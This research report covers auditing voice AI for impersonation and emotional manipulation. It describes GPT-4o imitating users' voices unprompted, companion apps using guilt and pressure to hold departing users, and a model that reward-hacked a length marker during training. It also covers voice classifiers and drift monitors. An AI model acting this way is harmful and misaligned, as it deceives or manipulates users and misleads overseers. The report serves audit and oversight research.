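There are no labels for the intention behind a model's speech. An actor can say that a director asked for sadness, but when an assistant sounds sad without being asked, nobody has chosen that emotion. A label for the model's "intention" would have to state which internal process produced the sadness, which is what interpretability researchers are trying to discover. More annotation could help them identify which replies need explaining, but not what caused the emotion.

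## Evidence from deployed systems on voice impersonation

Impersonation should be one of the easier problems to audit from outside, because the developer knows which voice the assistant was supposed to use. A reply in any other voice is an error, and software can check for it without using any information about how the model works. Tone is harder to audit because listeners may disagree about what it meant.

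### GPT-4o and the user's voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model that uses a single neural network to process and generate both text and audio. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one example described by The Decoder, the model shouted "No!" and continued in a voice like the user's. OpenAI called such cases rare but gave no rate.

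GPT-4o may imitate users because of how OpenAI sets its voice. The system message, which precedes the conversation, contains a recording of the chosen preset voice, and OpenAI trained the model to reply in that voice. The model therefore learned to copy a voice from its context, which also contains the user's speech. When it imitates the user, it could be applying the same skill to the wrong recording. OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation, and testing it properly would require access to the model's hidden states.

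OpenAI also built a classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and blocks the output if it doesn't match the preset voice. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every deviation (a recall of 1.0). Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

The perfect recall doesn't show that the classifier would catch every deviation. The test included other preset voices, recordings of people, and clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt. A different preset is probably easier to catch than a voice that drifts gradually towards the user's, but OpenAI reported one recall figure for all of them. It also counted only "meaningful" deviations and didn't give the number of clips. If the test had 100 clips with deviations, a classifier that misses 3 per cent of deviations could have caught them all by luck.

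Outsiders can see GPT-4o refuse a request without knowing whether the model's training or a filter around it is responsible. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that GPT-4o often refused to separate overlapping speakers, and attributed this to the model's avoidance of voices other than the presets. The model also tended to refuse one version of a test that asks whether two clips have the same speaker, but answered another version.

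### What developers report now

OpenAI's newer voice models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports on tests in which internal and external testers tried to make the models misbehave without the product's filters. The card describes voice cloning and impersonation as "policy-compliant by default", and OpenAI concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content and emotional reliance. This suggests that the models behaved well even without a classifier to stop them. But the card doesn't give the number of attempts, and a model that refuses to imitate someone on request could still imitate the user's voice by accident. OpenAI also published no precision or recall for a voice classifier this time.

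One of the card's evaluations would be unlikely to reveal the model unintentionally imitating a user's voice. OpenAI transcribed recordings from users who had agreed to share them, generated replies and rated the replies for safety. If the model received only the transcripts, it had no recording of a user's voice to imitate.

Developers can now add custom voices, which creates another route to impersonation. According to OpenAI's guide to custom voices, to clone a voice, a customer must upload a sample of up to 60 seconds and a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent statement. The system rejects the request if the voices in the two recordings don't match. xAI's *Custom Voices* describes a similar procedure, in which a speech recogniser checks that the speaker has read a verification phrase and the software then compares the voice in that clip with the voice in the full recording.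 Neither company gives error rates for its comparison.

xAI says that nobody can clone a voice from an existing recording. However, xAI's developer documentation also describes a service that lets enterprise customers create a voice from an audio file. These customers may have to pass equivalent checks, and an auditor should find out which ones apply.

OpenAI also lets customers create a voice from a written description, without a consent recording. It tells them not to request an imitation of a named person and warns that the resulting voices may not be unique, so a customer who follows every rule could still get a voice that sounds like a real person.

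### Consent checks in cloning products

Independent testers have found weak consent checks in specialised cloning products. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers easily cloned voices from publicly available audio with those four companies' products, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

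According to NBC Miami, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked customers only to tick a box confirming that they had permission. Resemble AI required a live recording, but Consumer Reports easily got round this requirement. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which was somewhat more effective.

A company may reserve its stronger checks for customers on more expensive plans. In *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* (2024), Proof News tested the $5-a-month version of ElevenLabs. The company pointed out that its $99-a-month professional version made users complete a "voice CAPTCHA". ElevenLabs also blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, a safeguard that Biometric Update mentions in its coverage of the Consumer Reports study. This doesn't protect a private person whose voice a scammer wants to use in calls to relatives.

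Companies may have changed their products since these tests. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) suggests that at least one product still had serious gaps 16 months after the Consumer Reports study. Its testers used Speechify to clone the voices of a public figure and a private person, and judged the consent checks ineffective. The document was written to support a legal case against the company, so it isn't neutral, but its result agrees with the earlier one.

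There is less evidence about how often the stronger checks work. In April, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published letters in which Senator Maggie Hassan asked voice-cloning companies for some of the missing figures. She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone protected voices it had detected, how many it had stopped in real time, and what success rate it estimated for these efforts.

In most of these cases, we already know that the impersonation happened because a customer uploaded someone else's voice, so interpretability would add little. Better consent checks would do more to prevent such impersonation. But consent checks can't show whether an assistant with a licensed voice will keep using that voice.

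### Comparing a reply with a reference voice

An auditor can check this from the audio alone. The first step is to collect reference recordings of the approved voice, preferably from the product itself. A speaker-recognition model turns each recording into a speaker embedding, and the auditor averages the embeddings into a reference vector a. The same model then turns a new reply into a vector b. The usual measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

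cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If a is (3, 4) and b is (4, 3), then a · b = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A reply with the vector (5, 0) would score 15/25 = 0.6 against a.

The auditor then chooses a threshold. At 0.7, the first reply would pass and the second would trigger an alarm, which would be false if that reply was in the approved voice. The check would miss any reply in another voice that scored above 0.7. Raising the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms.

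The auditor needs recordings of known speakers to choose the threshold. These should include laughter, whispering and every language the product supports, because the approved voice may score poorly when it sounds unusual. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o's safeguard might disconnect more non-English conversations than necessary.

To look for imitation of a particular person, the auditor uses that person's recordings as the reference and flags high scores. Checking against more people produces more false matches. If the threshold wrongly matches one unrelated voice in 10,000 and the errors are independent, a new voice compared with 500 public figures has a 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent chance of falsely matching at least one of them. The errors also tend to repeat, since an assistant whose preset voice resembles one of the 500 could trigger the same false match across many replies.

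Speaker embeddings agree only moderately with human listeners, so someone should listen to the replies that trigger alarms.

### When most alarms are false

A precision of 0.96 may suggest that 96 per cent of alarms in everyday use would be correct. But precision depends on how common deviations are, and a test set normally contains far more of them than ordinary use. Let π be the share of test cases that are deviations, r the recall, P the precision and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm. Then

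f = r × (1/P − 1) × π / (1 − π).

OpenAI published r = 1.0 and P = 0.96 for English but not π, so the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from very low to quite high. The table applies three possible values of π to a million conversations, assuming the model uses a wrong voice in 100 of them and the classifier catches all 100.

| Deviations in the test set | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are correct |
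|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.17% | about 41,700 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.46% | about 4,630 | 2% |
| 1% | 0.042% | about 420 | 19% |

At the false-alarm rate in the first row, the system would cut off one ordinary conversation in 24. Customers would surely notice that, so the real rate was probably lower. Even in the last row, about four in five alarms would be false.

How much this matters depends on how the alarms are used. In the last row, an auditor would have about 520 clips to check, which would take about an hour and a half at ten seconds each. An automatic system would end 420 ordinary conversations to stop 100 imitations, which a developer might consider worthwhile. But anyone who counted every alarm as an imitation would overstate the problem fivefold.

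### Verification and detection with new generators

Speaker verification has become a weak way to protect an account. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* reports that modern cloning models trained on very small samples can easily bypass commercial verification systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication, according to BGR's *AI Voice Cloning Apps Should Terrify You*. His claim is not a measurement, but it is consistent with the study's findings.

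This failure matters less for an impersonation audit. An auditor is looking for clones that match the person they imitate, so the audit would flag a clone that matches a customer well enough to get past a bank. The greater risk for the auditor is a clone that people recognise but that gets a low similarity score. This could happen if a new generator reproduces the features people notice but not those the speaker-recognition model uses.

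The same study found that detectors of synthetic speech generalise poorly across methods of synthesis, so a good result on familiar generators is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a new one. A detector would add almost nothing to an audit of a voice assistant, because every reply is synthetic. Detectors are more useful for checking that a real person is giving consent and for investigating clips of unknown origin.

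### Where the voice could have come from

An auditor who listens to a suspicious reply may agree that it sounds like a real person who never gave permission, but can't tell from the voice similarity score why it does.

The developer's preset voice may itself be unauthorised. Resemble AI (2026), which sells voice technology, describes a lawsuit in which two actors said that Lovo had turned recordings from one-off jobs into voices for sale without their knowledge. Lovo went bankrupt, which put the case on hold before a court could decide it. If the actors were right, replies in those voices would still have passed any comparison with the preset, because the preset was made from the same unauthorised recordings. An auditor would need contracts and records of who made the recordings, which no analysis of the model could replace.

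If the wrong voice resembles the user's, the user's audio is the likely source. The resemblance isn't proof, because the preset voice may already sound like the user. With a saved conversation, a developer could test this by converting the user's speech to a different voice, keeping the words, and regenerating the reply many times from just before the voice switched. If the wrong voice then resembled the new speaker, the user's audio would be the source. The same test works for other voices from earlier in the conversation, such as a relative who spoke briefly or a television in the background.

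These tests require good logs but no knowledge of the model's internals. Besides the tokens and random noise needed to replay a reply, the log should include the audio the model received, the preset and the model version. Keeping these logs creates a privacy risk, because a company that stores recordings to guard against imitation also builds a collection of its users' voices. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose Zero Data Retention, which leaves no stored session recordings to examine. Storing only speaker embeddings would take less space, but embeddings can also identify people.

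Logs and reruns can identify the recording that the model copied, but not the mechanism that selected it. An internal method could help explain why the model copied the wrong recording. Researchers could patch the components that carry information from the system message's voice sample, and then those that carry it from the user's audio, to see which ones restore the approved voice. This would resemble the work that traced Whisper's loops to particular attention heads, and it might lead to a repair.

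A voice learned from the training data is harder to trace. If no recording of the person appears in the conversation, the developer could search the training data for similar voices. A close match would suggest that the model may have learned the voice from those recordings, but only retraining the model without them would test this directly. People who have the model but not its training data could look for an internal feature that responds to the person's voice and check whether suppressing that feature removes the resemblance. If it does, that would show that the model represents something distinctive about the voice, but not which recordings it learned this from.

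The resemblance could also be accidental. At a false-match rate of one in 10,000, a synthetic voice would match about 6,000 people in a country of 60 million adults, so finding one of them is weak evidence of copying. A match with the user on the line is much stronger evidence. Logs can rule out a copy from the conversation, and a search of the training data can provide evidence against a learned imitation. Examining the model's internals is unlikely to prove that a resemblance is accidental, because failing to find a feature for a person doesn't mean that the model has none.

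### Predicting a change of voice

Logs record only what has already happened, so they can't be used to predict a change of voice. A classifier run on the output audio also needs some speech before it can recognise a change. If it needs a second, the product must either play that second or delay all of its speech by a second. GPT-4o took 320 milliseconds on average to respond to audio, so an extra second would roughly quadruple the wait.

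A monitor inside the model could in principle react sooner, because the model computes its hidden states before the codec tokens. A probe on those states might detect that the model is about to use another voice before any of it is played. Vigneaux and Cole traced a question's rising pitch to the large network's hidden states, which gives some reason for optimism. But pitch at the end of a sentence differs from speaker identity, so a monitor for voice changes would need its own test.

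The monitor would also need training examples, and real deviations are rare. Researchers could provoke them by weakening the influence of the preset's voice sample, though an artificial deviation might look different inside the model from a spontaneous one. A fair test would use spontaneous deviations that the monitor had not seen in training and compare its warning time with an output classifier's at the same false-alarm rate. If the monitor gave only one extra 80-millisecond frame of warning, it would be simpler to delay playback slightly.

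## User studies and tests of emotional manipulation by voice

An audit for emotional manipulation has to start with a definition, whereas an audit for impersonation can compare a reply with the approved voice. A workable definition is influence that acts on people's feelings in a way they would not endorse if they understood it. A caller who has had bad news may be glad that the assistant speaks gently, and would still be glad after learning that its developer designed it to. The same caller would probably object if they learned that the voice turns plaintive whenever someone tries to hang up.

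*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) uses a narrower definition of manipulation, which applies to the end of a conversation. A manipulative message invokes a particular emotion, such as guilt, after the user has signalled that they are leaving, and tries to override that intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability. A recording can show the timing and the emotion, but it is much harder to show from a recording that the system was trying to override the user's intention.

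### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely.

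A pleading tone would probably not count as subliminal, because Recital 29, which explains the ban, describes subliminal components as stimuli that people cannot perceive. To fall under the ban, it would have to count as manipulative or deceptive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require it.

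A voice system may legally use ordinary warmth. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as long as the system's objectives and workings are explained. It is unclear what such an explanation would look like for a tone of voice. In principle, the guidelines also exclude from the ban systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. Keeping someone on a call for another minute would hardly qualify, but an expensive purchase or months of dependence might. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) recommends that the Act clearly recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation. Recital 29 already mentions psychological health, but dependence can build up over many conversations that each seem harmless.

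The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that took effect in July 2026 removed nothing already in force and added two prohibited practices. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that these concern sexual content and started to apply on 2 December. Breaches of Article 5 can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the bans, partly because the fines are so high.

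If one company makes both the assistant and the underlying model, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that on 29 August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests for information. The requests covered model safety and security, copyright and summaries of training data, but not tone of voice.

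### The trial of ChatGPT's voice modes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that compared ChatGPT's voice modes with text. The researchers asked 981 people to chat with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversation.

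People used the text version for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 and the engaging voice for 6.16. After adjusting for time spent, both voice groups reported slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than the text group. For dependence, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, the regression coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. These advantages faded with heavier use. Among people who talked for longer each day, the neutral voice was associated with less contact with other people and more problematic use than text was.

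Adjusting for time makes these results harder to interpret, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. If an engaging voice fosters dependence by getting people to talk longer, controlling for time removes part of that effect. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any version was better than not using one.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions for the engaging voice changed its words as well as its intonation, and they treat each version as a whole experience. The trial therefore can't show what the tone did by itself, which is its main limitation for an audit of vocal delivery.

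The team randomly assigned people in the voice groups to hear either Ember, which resembles a male speaker, or Sol, which resembles a female one. In an exploratory analysis, those who heard a voice of the opposite gender ended the study lonelier and more dependent, with coefficients of 0.17 and 0.16. These are larger than the differences between voice and text, but the team tested many such associations, and some will look significant by chance.

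### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The clearest evidence of emotional manipulation by chatbots comes from text-only chats. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o write the user's messages in short chats with six companion apps. Each chat ended with a goodbye from a prepared list, and the researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. Two of them then checked the replies for tactics such as guilt, pressure to answer or hints that the user would miss something.

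At least one tactic appeared in 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, had none, so a companion app can evidently respond without these tactics when a user wants to leave.

To measure the effect, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. People who received an ordinary farewell sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When it gave a needy reply, saying it existed solely for the user, they sent 0.93 messages and stayed for 42 seconds.

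Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the unfinished message, while anger led people to send short replies to the more forceful messages. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Users restated their wish to leave in about 75 per cent of 250 conversations that continued. However, participants said goodbye when instructed to, so some may not have wanted to leave yet. The effect could be smaller among people who need to leave.

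All of the manipulation in this experiment was in the words, so we can't tell from it whether a spoken "Please don't leave" would be harder to refuse than a written one or would annoy people more.

### Changing the delivery

*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests vocal delivery more closely. Thirty-six Mandarin speakers, mostly in their early twenties, listened to a synthetic female voice recommend products and answer questions. The voice was either neutral or in one of five styles, such as authoritative, friendly or emotional, at normal or exaggerated strength.

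In the shopping task, the product the researchers wanted to promote received 2.9 per cent of choices with a neutral voice, 35.3 per cent with an authoritative voice, and 61.7 per cent with an exaggerated authoritative voice. When the voice presented false information, the authoritative style raised selection of the target answer from 22.7 to 77.3 per cent, and the emotional style from 27.2 to 81.8 per cent.

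More emotion in the voice didn't always increase trust or intention to buy. A moderately emotional voice raised people's intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale, but exaggerating the emotion removed most of the gain. In one of the question-answering tasks, a friendly voice lowered trust from 4.91 to 4.42, and an urgent one lowered it from 4.78 to 3.85. An auditor who assumed that a more emotional voice is always more manipulative would therefore misjudge some cases.

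The large effects need replication with more people. Neutral speech led to the target answer 22.7, 27.2 or 34.8 per cent of the time, depending on which style it was compared with, so chance or the choice of material mattered. An option can also gain attention just by sounding different from the options around it. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues adjusted some of the text to suit each voice, so even this study doesn't fully separate delivery from words.

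In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), synthetic voices that differed in gender and extroversion read the same script, but the researchers based each voice on a single human recording. They note that listeners might respond to that speaker's quirks instead of the intended trait. The study concerns perceived personality, but a study of manipulation would also need several speakers for each style to separate the effect of the style from that of the speaker.

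### A contrast test for vocal delivery

Researchers who studied companion apps could find guilt appeals by reading the apps' messages. A transcript would help little if the assistant said "Okay. I'm always here if you need me" in a trembling voice, because the same words can sound friendly or reproachful.

A contrast test could detect a change in delivery by keeping the reply's words and preset voice constant while changing the user's situation. The auditor should vary the user's mood separately from whether the user is trying to leave, since people who are leaving may also sound upset.

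To vary the user's mood, the auditor can borrow a method from *Reading the Mood Behind Words* (2026), a study of virtual-reality agents. The study had speakers say nine sentences in happy, sad and angry voices, using sentences that raters had not agreed expressed any particular emotion. The auditor could have several actors record similar sentences both calmly and in distress. To vary whether the user intends to leave, the auditor has to change the words, for example by comparing "I'm going to head off now" with a sentence of similar length about something else.

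A developer can keep the wording of the reply constant by inserting a chosen sentence into the model's text stream and letting the model generate only the audio. Researchers without this access could ask the assistant to repeat the sentence, but it might then recite the words instead of responding to the user. They could also collect many ordinary replies and compare only those that contain the same phrase.

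A cascade makes a good control because the user's situation can't affect its delivery once the reply's text is fixed. If the test found a consistent shift in a cascade's delivery, the auditor would know the test was faulty.

Software can measure pitch and pace, but listeners who don't know the user's situation should judge the emotion, because automatic scorers make too many errors on synthetic speech. The table shows invented results for 100 replies in each situation, all with the same words and preset voice.

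| User's situation (invented data) | Average pitch | Syllables per second | Replies that most listeners called pleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, staying | 200 Hz | 4.5 | 5% |
| Distressed, staying | 190 Hz | 3.9 | 8% |
| Calm, leaving | 212 Hz | 4.1 | 26% |
| Distressed, leaving | 202 Hz | 3.5 | 29% |

When the user is distressed, the model speaks more slowly and its pitch drops by 10 Hz, whether or not the user is leaving. This could be ordinary gentleness. When the user is leaving, the model's pitch rises by 12 Hz, or about one semitone, and a pleading tone becomes 21 percentage points more common, even if the user is calm.

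To check whether chance could explain the rise in pitch, we can assume that individual replies have a standard deviation of 20 Hz. The standard error of the difference is then 20 × √(2/100) ≈ 2.8 Hz, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 18 Hz. For the pleading tone, the interval is about 11 to 31 percentage points. Both intervals assume that the replies are independent, so a hundred replies to one actor's recording would be much weaker evidence than a hundred replies to recordings by many actors.

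The test would show that the voice changes, but not that the change affects anyone. To test for an effect, the auditor could repeat the goodbye experiment with sound, randomly assigning people to hear a plain or a pleading version of the same farewell. If 20 per cent continued after the plain version and 30 per cent after the pleading one, the auditor would need about 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.1² = 300 people per group to detect the difference with 80 per cent power. The auditor would still have to show that staying on the line harmed people.

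### Why the voice might change

If a real assistant produced the results in the table, the pleading tone might serve to keep the user talking, but it might also mirror the user's tone or follow the text of the conversation.

The contrast test rules out some versions of these explanations. The reply's words were always the same, so they can't have caused the difference. In everyday use they could, since a model that writes "You're leaving already?" may read the line sadly because the words are sad. Simple mirroring also explains the result poorly, because the model used the pleading tone with calm users too. But people often sound a little regretful when they say goodbye, and an actor's "calm" recording might contain a trace of regret that the model could mirror.

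The model may also have learned from human conversations that farewells sound wistful. It would then respond to the user's words as many people do, with no tendency to prolong the call. This wistful tone could sound identical to one that training encouraged because it kept users talking, so measuring the output can't distinguish them.

A claim that the tone "serves" to keep the user on the call can be about the model's training or about its computation during the call. The claim about training would be that the developer rewarded longer conversations, which made pleading farewells more common. Researchers could test this without analyzing hidden states, by checking training records and comparing model versions from before and after that reward.

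The other claim is that the model estimates what will make this user stay and adjusts its voice to match. To test this, researchers would need to find an internal state that predicts whether the user will stay, change it, and see whether the tone changes while the words remain the same. They could also tell the model early in the conversation that this user stays longer when the assistant is brisk. If the model then sounded brisk when the user said goodbye, its tone would seem to depend on the expected effect. If it still sounded pleading, it might only be following a habit, though training for engagement could have produced that habit.

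To test for mirroring, researchers could copy the hidden states that carry a distressed user's emotion into a conversation with a calm user. If the model then replied in the tone it normally uses with distressed users, the user's emotion would be one cause of that tone. Similarly, researchers could test how a user's leaving affects the reply by replacing the hidden states for "I'm going to head off now" with those for an ordinary sentence.

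Existing experiments cover parts of this. Vigneaux and Cole used swaps to trace a question's rising pitch inside two speech generators, and the IndexTTS2 study found features that make a voice sound sadder. Peng and Nuchged showed that a model can register a user's emotion without using it in its answer, so finding the emotion in the hidden states would not be enough to show that the model mirrors it. None of these experiments involved a user trying to leave or tested whether the voice changed to keep someone talking.

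### Whether behaviour is enough for regulators

Regulators may not need to determine the assistant's purpose. The harm to a caller depends on what the assistant does and how the caller responds, and Article 5 covers a technique's effect as well as its objective. If regulators had to prove an internal purpose, developers could escape the rule because nobody can yet explain their models. In its guidelines, the Commission also expects chatbot providers to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before release, and an auditor can test how well these work without examining the model's internals.

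This view is persuasive for deciding whether a product should stay on the market in its current form, but it is weakened by the word "purposefully". A developer could argue that a wistful goodbye copied from human speech is not a purposefully manipulative technique, whatever its effect. The training objective and the company's internal messages would probably be better evidence of purpose than anything researchers can currently find in hidden states.

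Behavioural evidence is less useful for choosing a repair. If the assistant sounds pleading because it mirrors the user's distress too strongly, the developer could limit how much of the user's audio reaches the speech generator. That wouldn't help if the tone came from a reward for long conversations, in which case the developer would need to change the reward and retrain the model. After either repair, the auditor could rerun the contrast test to see whether the pleading had stopped.

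## Which research investments would most improve audits

To run the contrast test, an auditor would need recordings of users in different situations, a way to keep the reply's words constant, and listeners or a scorer to judge the delivery. Research funders could pay for these, or for tools that explain what happens inside the model. Seven investments look most relevant:

- a shared set of generated speech that varies the text, voice, emotion and user's state independently
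- scorers that researchers have validated against listeners
- open speech-to-speech models that come with trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs)
- readouts that translate hidden states into voice attributes
- codecs that store different attributes separately
- auditor access to random seeds, token logs and voice-conditioning inputs, which are the recordings or vectors that set the voice
- live monitors that detect when a voice drifts

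One plausible plan would first fund labelled speech and validated scorers, because researchers use them to check every internal method. It would then fund access to voice-conditioning inputs for impersonation audits and readouts for emotional manipulation audits. The evidence supports only part of this plan.

### Generated speech and scorers

A lack of listener labels already limits research on how speech generators work internally. In *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026) studied six systems that copy a voice from a short sample. They tried to steer 55 properties that software can measure, such as pitch and loudness. They also had human labels for 21 others, including whispering and a nasal voice, but didn't try to steer those because judging the results would have required new annotations.

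Studies of emotion often avoid this expense by relying on emotion2vec. *CoCoEmo* (2026) and *Cross-modal Consistency Guidance for Robust Emotion Control in Auto-Regressive TTS Models* (2025) both use it to score generated speech, as the IndexTTS2 and EmoSteer-TTS studies did. The cross-modal study's listening test covered only 14 samples. An error in emotion2vec could therefore affect a whole line of research. Ge and colleagues have found synthetic speech on which it fails badly.

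Better scorers seem achievable. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict listeners' ratings of speech. In one track, four to nine listeners rated how well each of 18,206 clips matched its intended emotion. The best entry's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the listeners' average ratings. At least four of the 14 sources of speech in the test were absent from the training data, but the overall correlation doesn't show how well the entry did on those sources.

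The contrast test requires comparing similar clips, which may be harder than rating one clip at a time. In another track, on the quality of cleaned-up recordings, the best correlation was 0.779 for rating a single clip but only 0.487 for rating the difference between two. Entries also picked the better clip less reliably when listeners heard little difference. If the same is true of emotion, a scorer could do well in a competition but still miss a slight pleading tone.

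A scorer must also measure what the auditor wants to know. The rubric in *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) scores whether a voice's emotion matches the content, so it would fail a cheerful condolence message but pass a pleading "Please don't go", because the tone suits the words. Auditors also need to know whether a scorer is responding to the voice or just to the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) has a useful design for testing this, in which audio language models receive the text alone, the audio alone, or both.

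An audit for emotional manipulation most needs data in which the user's state varies, and the VoiceMOS data don't vary it. Participants in the competition asked for future tests on long speech and full-duplex dialogue, and the organisers have begun exploring how to collect more data.

A pilot could take fairly little work. Combining 20 reply texts, five voices, four style instructions (one of them "no instruction") and the four user situations from the contrast test would give 1,600 combinations. Three samples of each would make 4,800 clips, and five listeners per clip would make 24,000 ratings. At 15 seconds per rating, the listening would take 100 hours. Recording the users and arranging for developers to hold the reply texts constant would probably take more effort.

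### Open models and readouts

Training an SAE also takes little compute. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* trained one on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, and the SAE takes up about 40 megabytes. Most of the work was collecting the hidden states. Each of the 250 million tokens that Koriagin and colleagues used has 896 numbers at every layer. At two bytes per number, storing one layer would take about 450 gigabytes. A developer could save other researchers much of this work by releasing the hidden states along with the SAE.

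The large open releases so far are for text models. *Qwen-Scope* is a collection of SAEs for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, and anyone can browse some of its features on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page. The Daily Pac's *Qwen AI Releases Qwen-Scope* (2026) names five of the seven models, and none of those five generates speech. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer model, but its makers trained it on programming text. Diwan and colleagues have put their speech features online and plan to release their code, but they studied text-to-speech systems, which don't respond to a user's voice.

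*Qwen-Scope* includes SAEs for Qwen3-8B, the model from which the OpenMOSS team built MOSS-Speech. Researchers could run these SAEs on MOSS-Speech and measure how accurately they reconstruct its hidden states for speech and for text. The SAEs may fit poorly because MOSS-Speech received a lot of further training, but the test would require very few resources.

Even an SAE trained on speech can miss a lot. At the layer where Koriagin and colleagues steered laughter, their SAE explained 82 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, so the cause of an odd tone could lie in the other 18 per cent. The labels given to features can also be unreliable. Diwan and colleagues had Gemini label 3,583 features of Qwen3-TTS, and 684 of the labels passed three automatic checks. When people used a sample of these 684 to decide which clips matched, they were right 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with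 50 per cent for guessing.

Open releases can also be misused. Anyone who can find the features that make a voice sound sad can use them to make a more manipulative voice, a risk the IndexTTS2 paper acknowledges.

Readouts are less certain to help because a probe can detect a property that has no effect on the output. Diwan and colleagues measured how well pairs of SAE features predicted each property and how well the same pairs steered it. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.2 in Qwen3-TTS and close to zero in two Fish Audio models. Probes could also predict many properties from random directions in the hidden states, but steering along random directions changed almost nothing. An auditor should trust a readout only after someone has changed the state it reads and heard the voice change.

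A model can also learn to write its own readout. *TiCo* trained Qwen2.5-Omni to insert time markers, such as "10.6 seconds", into its text to track how long its reply would take to speak. This reduced errors in reply length by a factor of 2.7. A developer could try the same approach with markers for tone.

*TiCo*'s training with these markers shows how such a readout could mislead. In the second stage, the main reward depended on how close the model's last marker was to the requested length, not on the length of the actual speech, so a model could earn it by writing a convenient number. The team found that reinforcement learning alone often led to reward hacking, so they added training on examples with measured times. A model rewarded for writing "calm" could similarly learn to write "calm" before speaking in a pleading voice.

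### Access, separate codecs and drift monitors

Auditor access depends more on agreements with developers than on new science. The developer can keep the weights and rerun conversations for the auditor, but the logs must include every way a voice enters the system. In CosyVoice2, for example, both the language model and the flow-matching decoder receive the voice sample, so an auditor who saw only the language model's inputs could miss the source of the voice. A developer could also mislead an auditor by choosing which conversations to share.

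Developers would have to rebuild their products to use codecs that separate speech attributes, and designs such as Kanade still leave prosody mixed with the words. An auditor would also have to check each codec for leakage between attributes.

Drift monitors that use only audio don't need the model's weights. In *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide a recording into three parts, compute a vector for each, and give a language model the similarities between neighbouring parts. The best version of this method had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 90.7 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent for a fixed similarity threshold.

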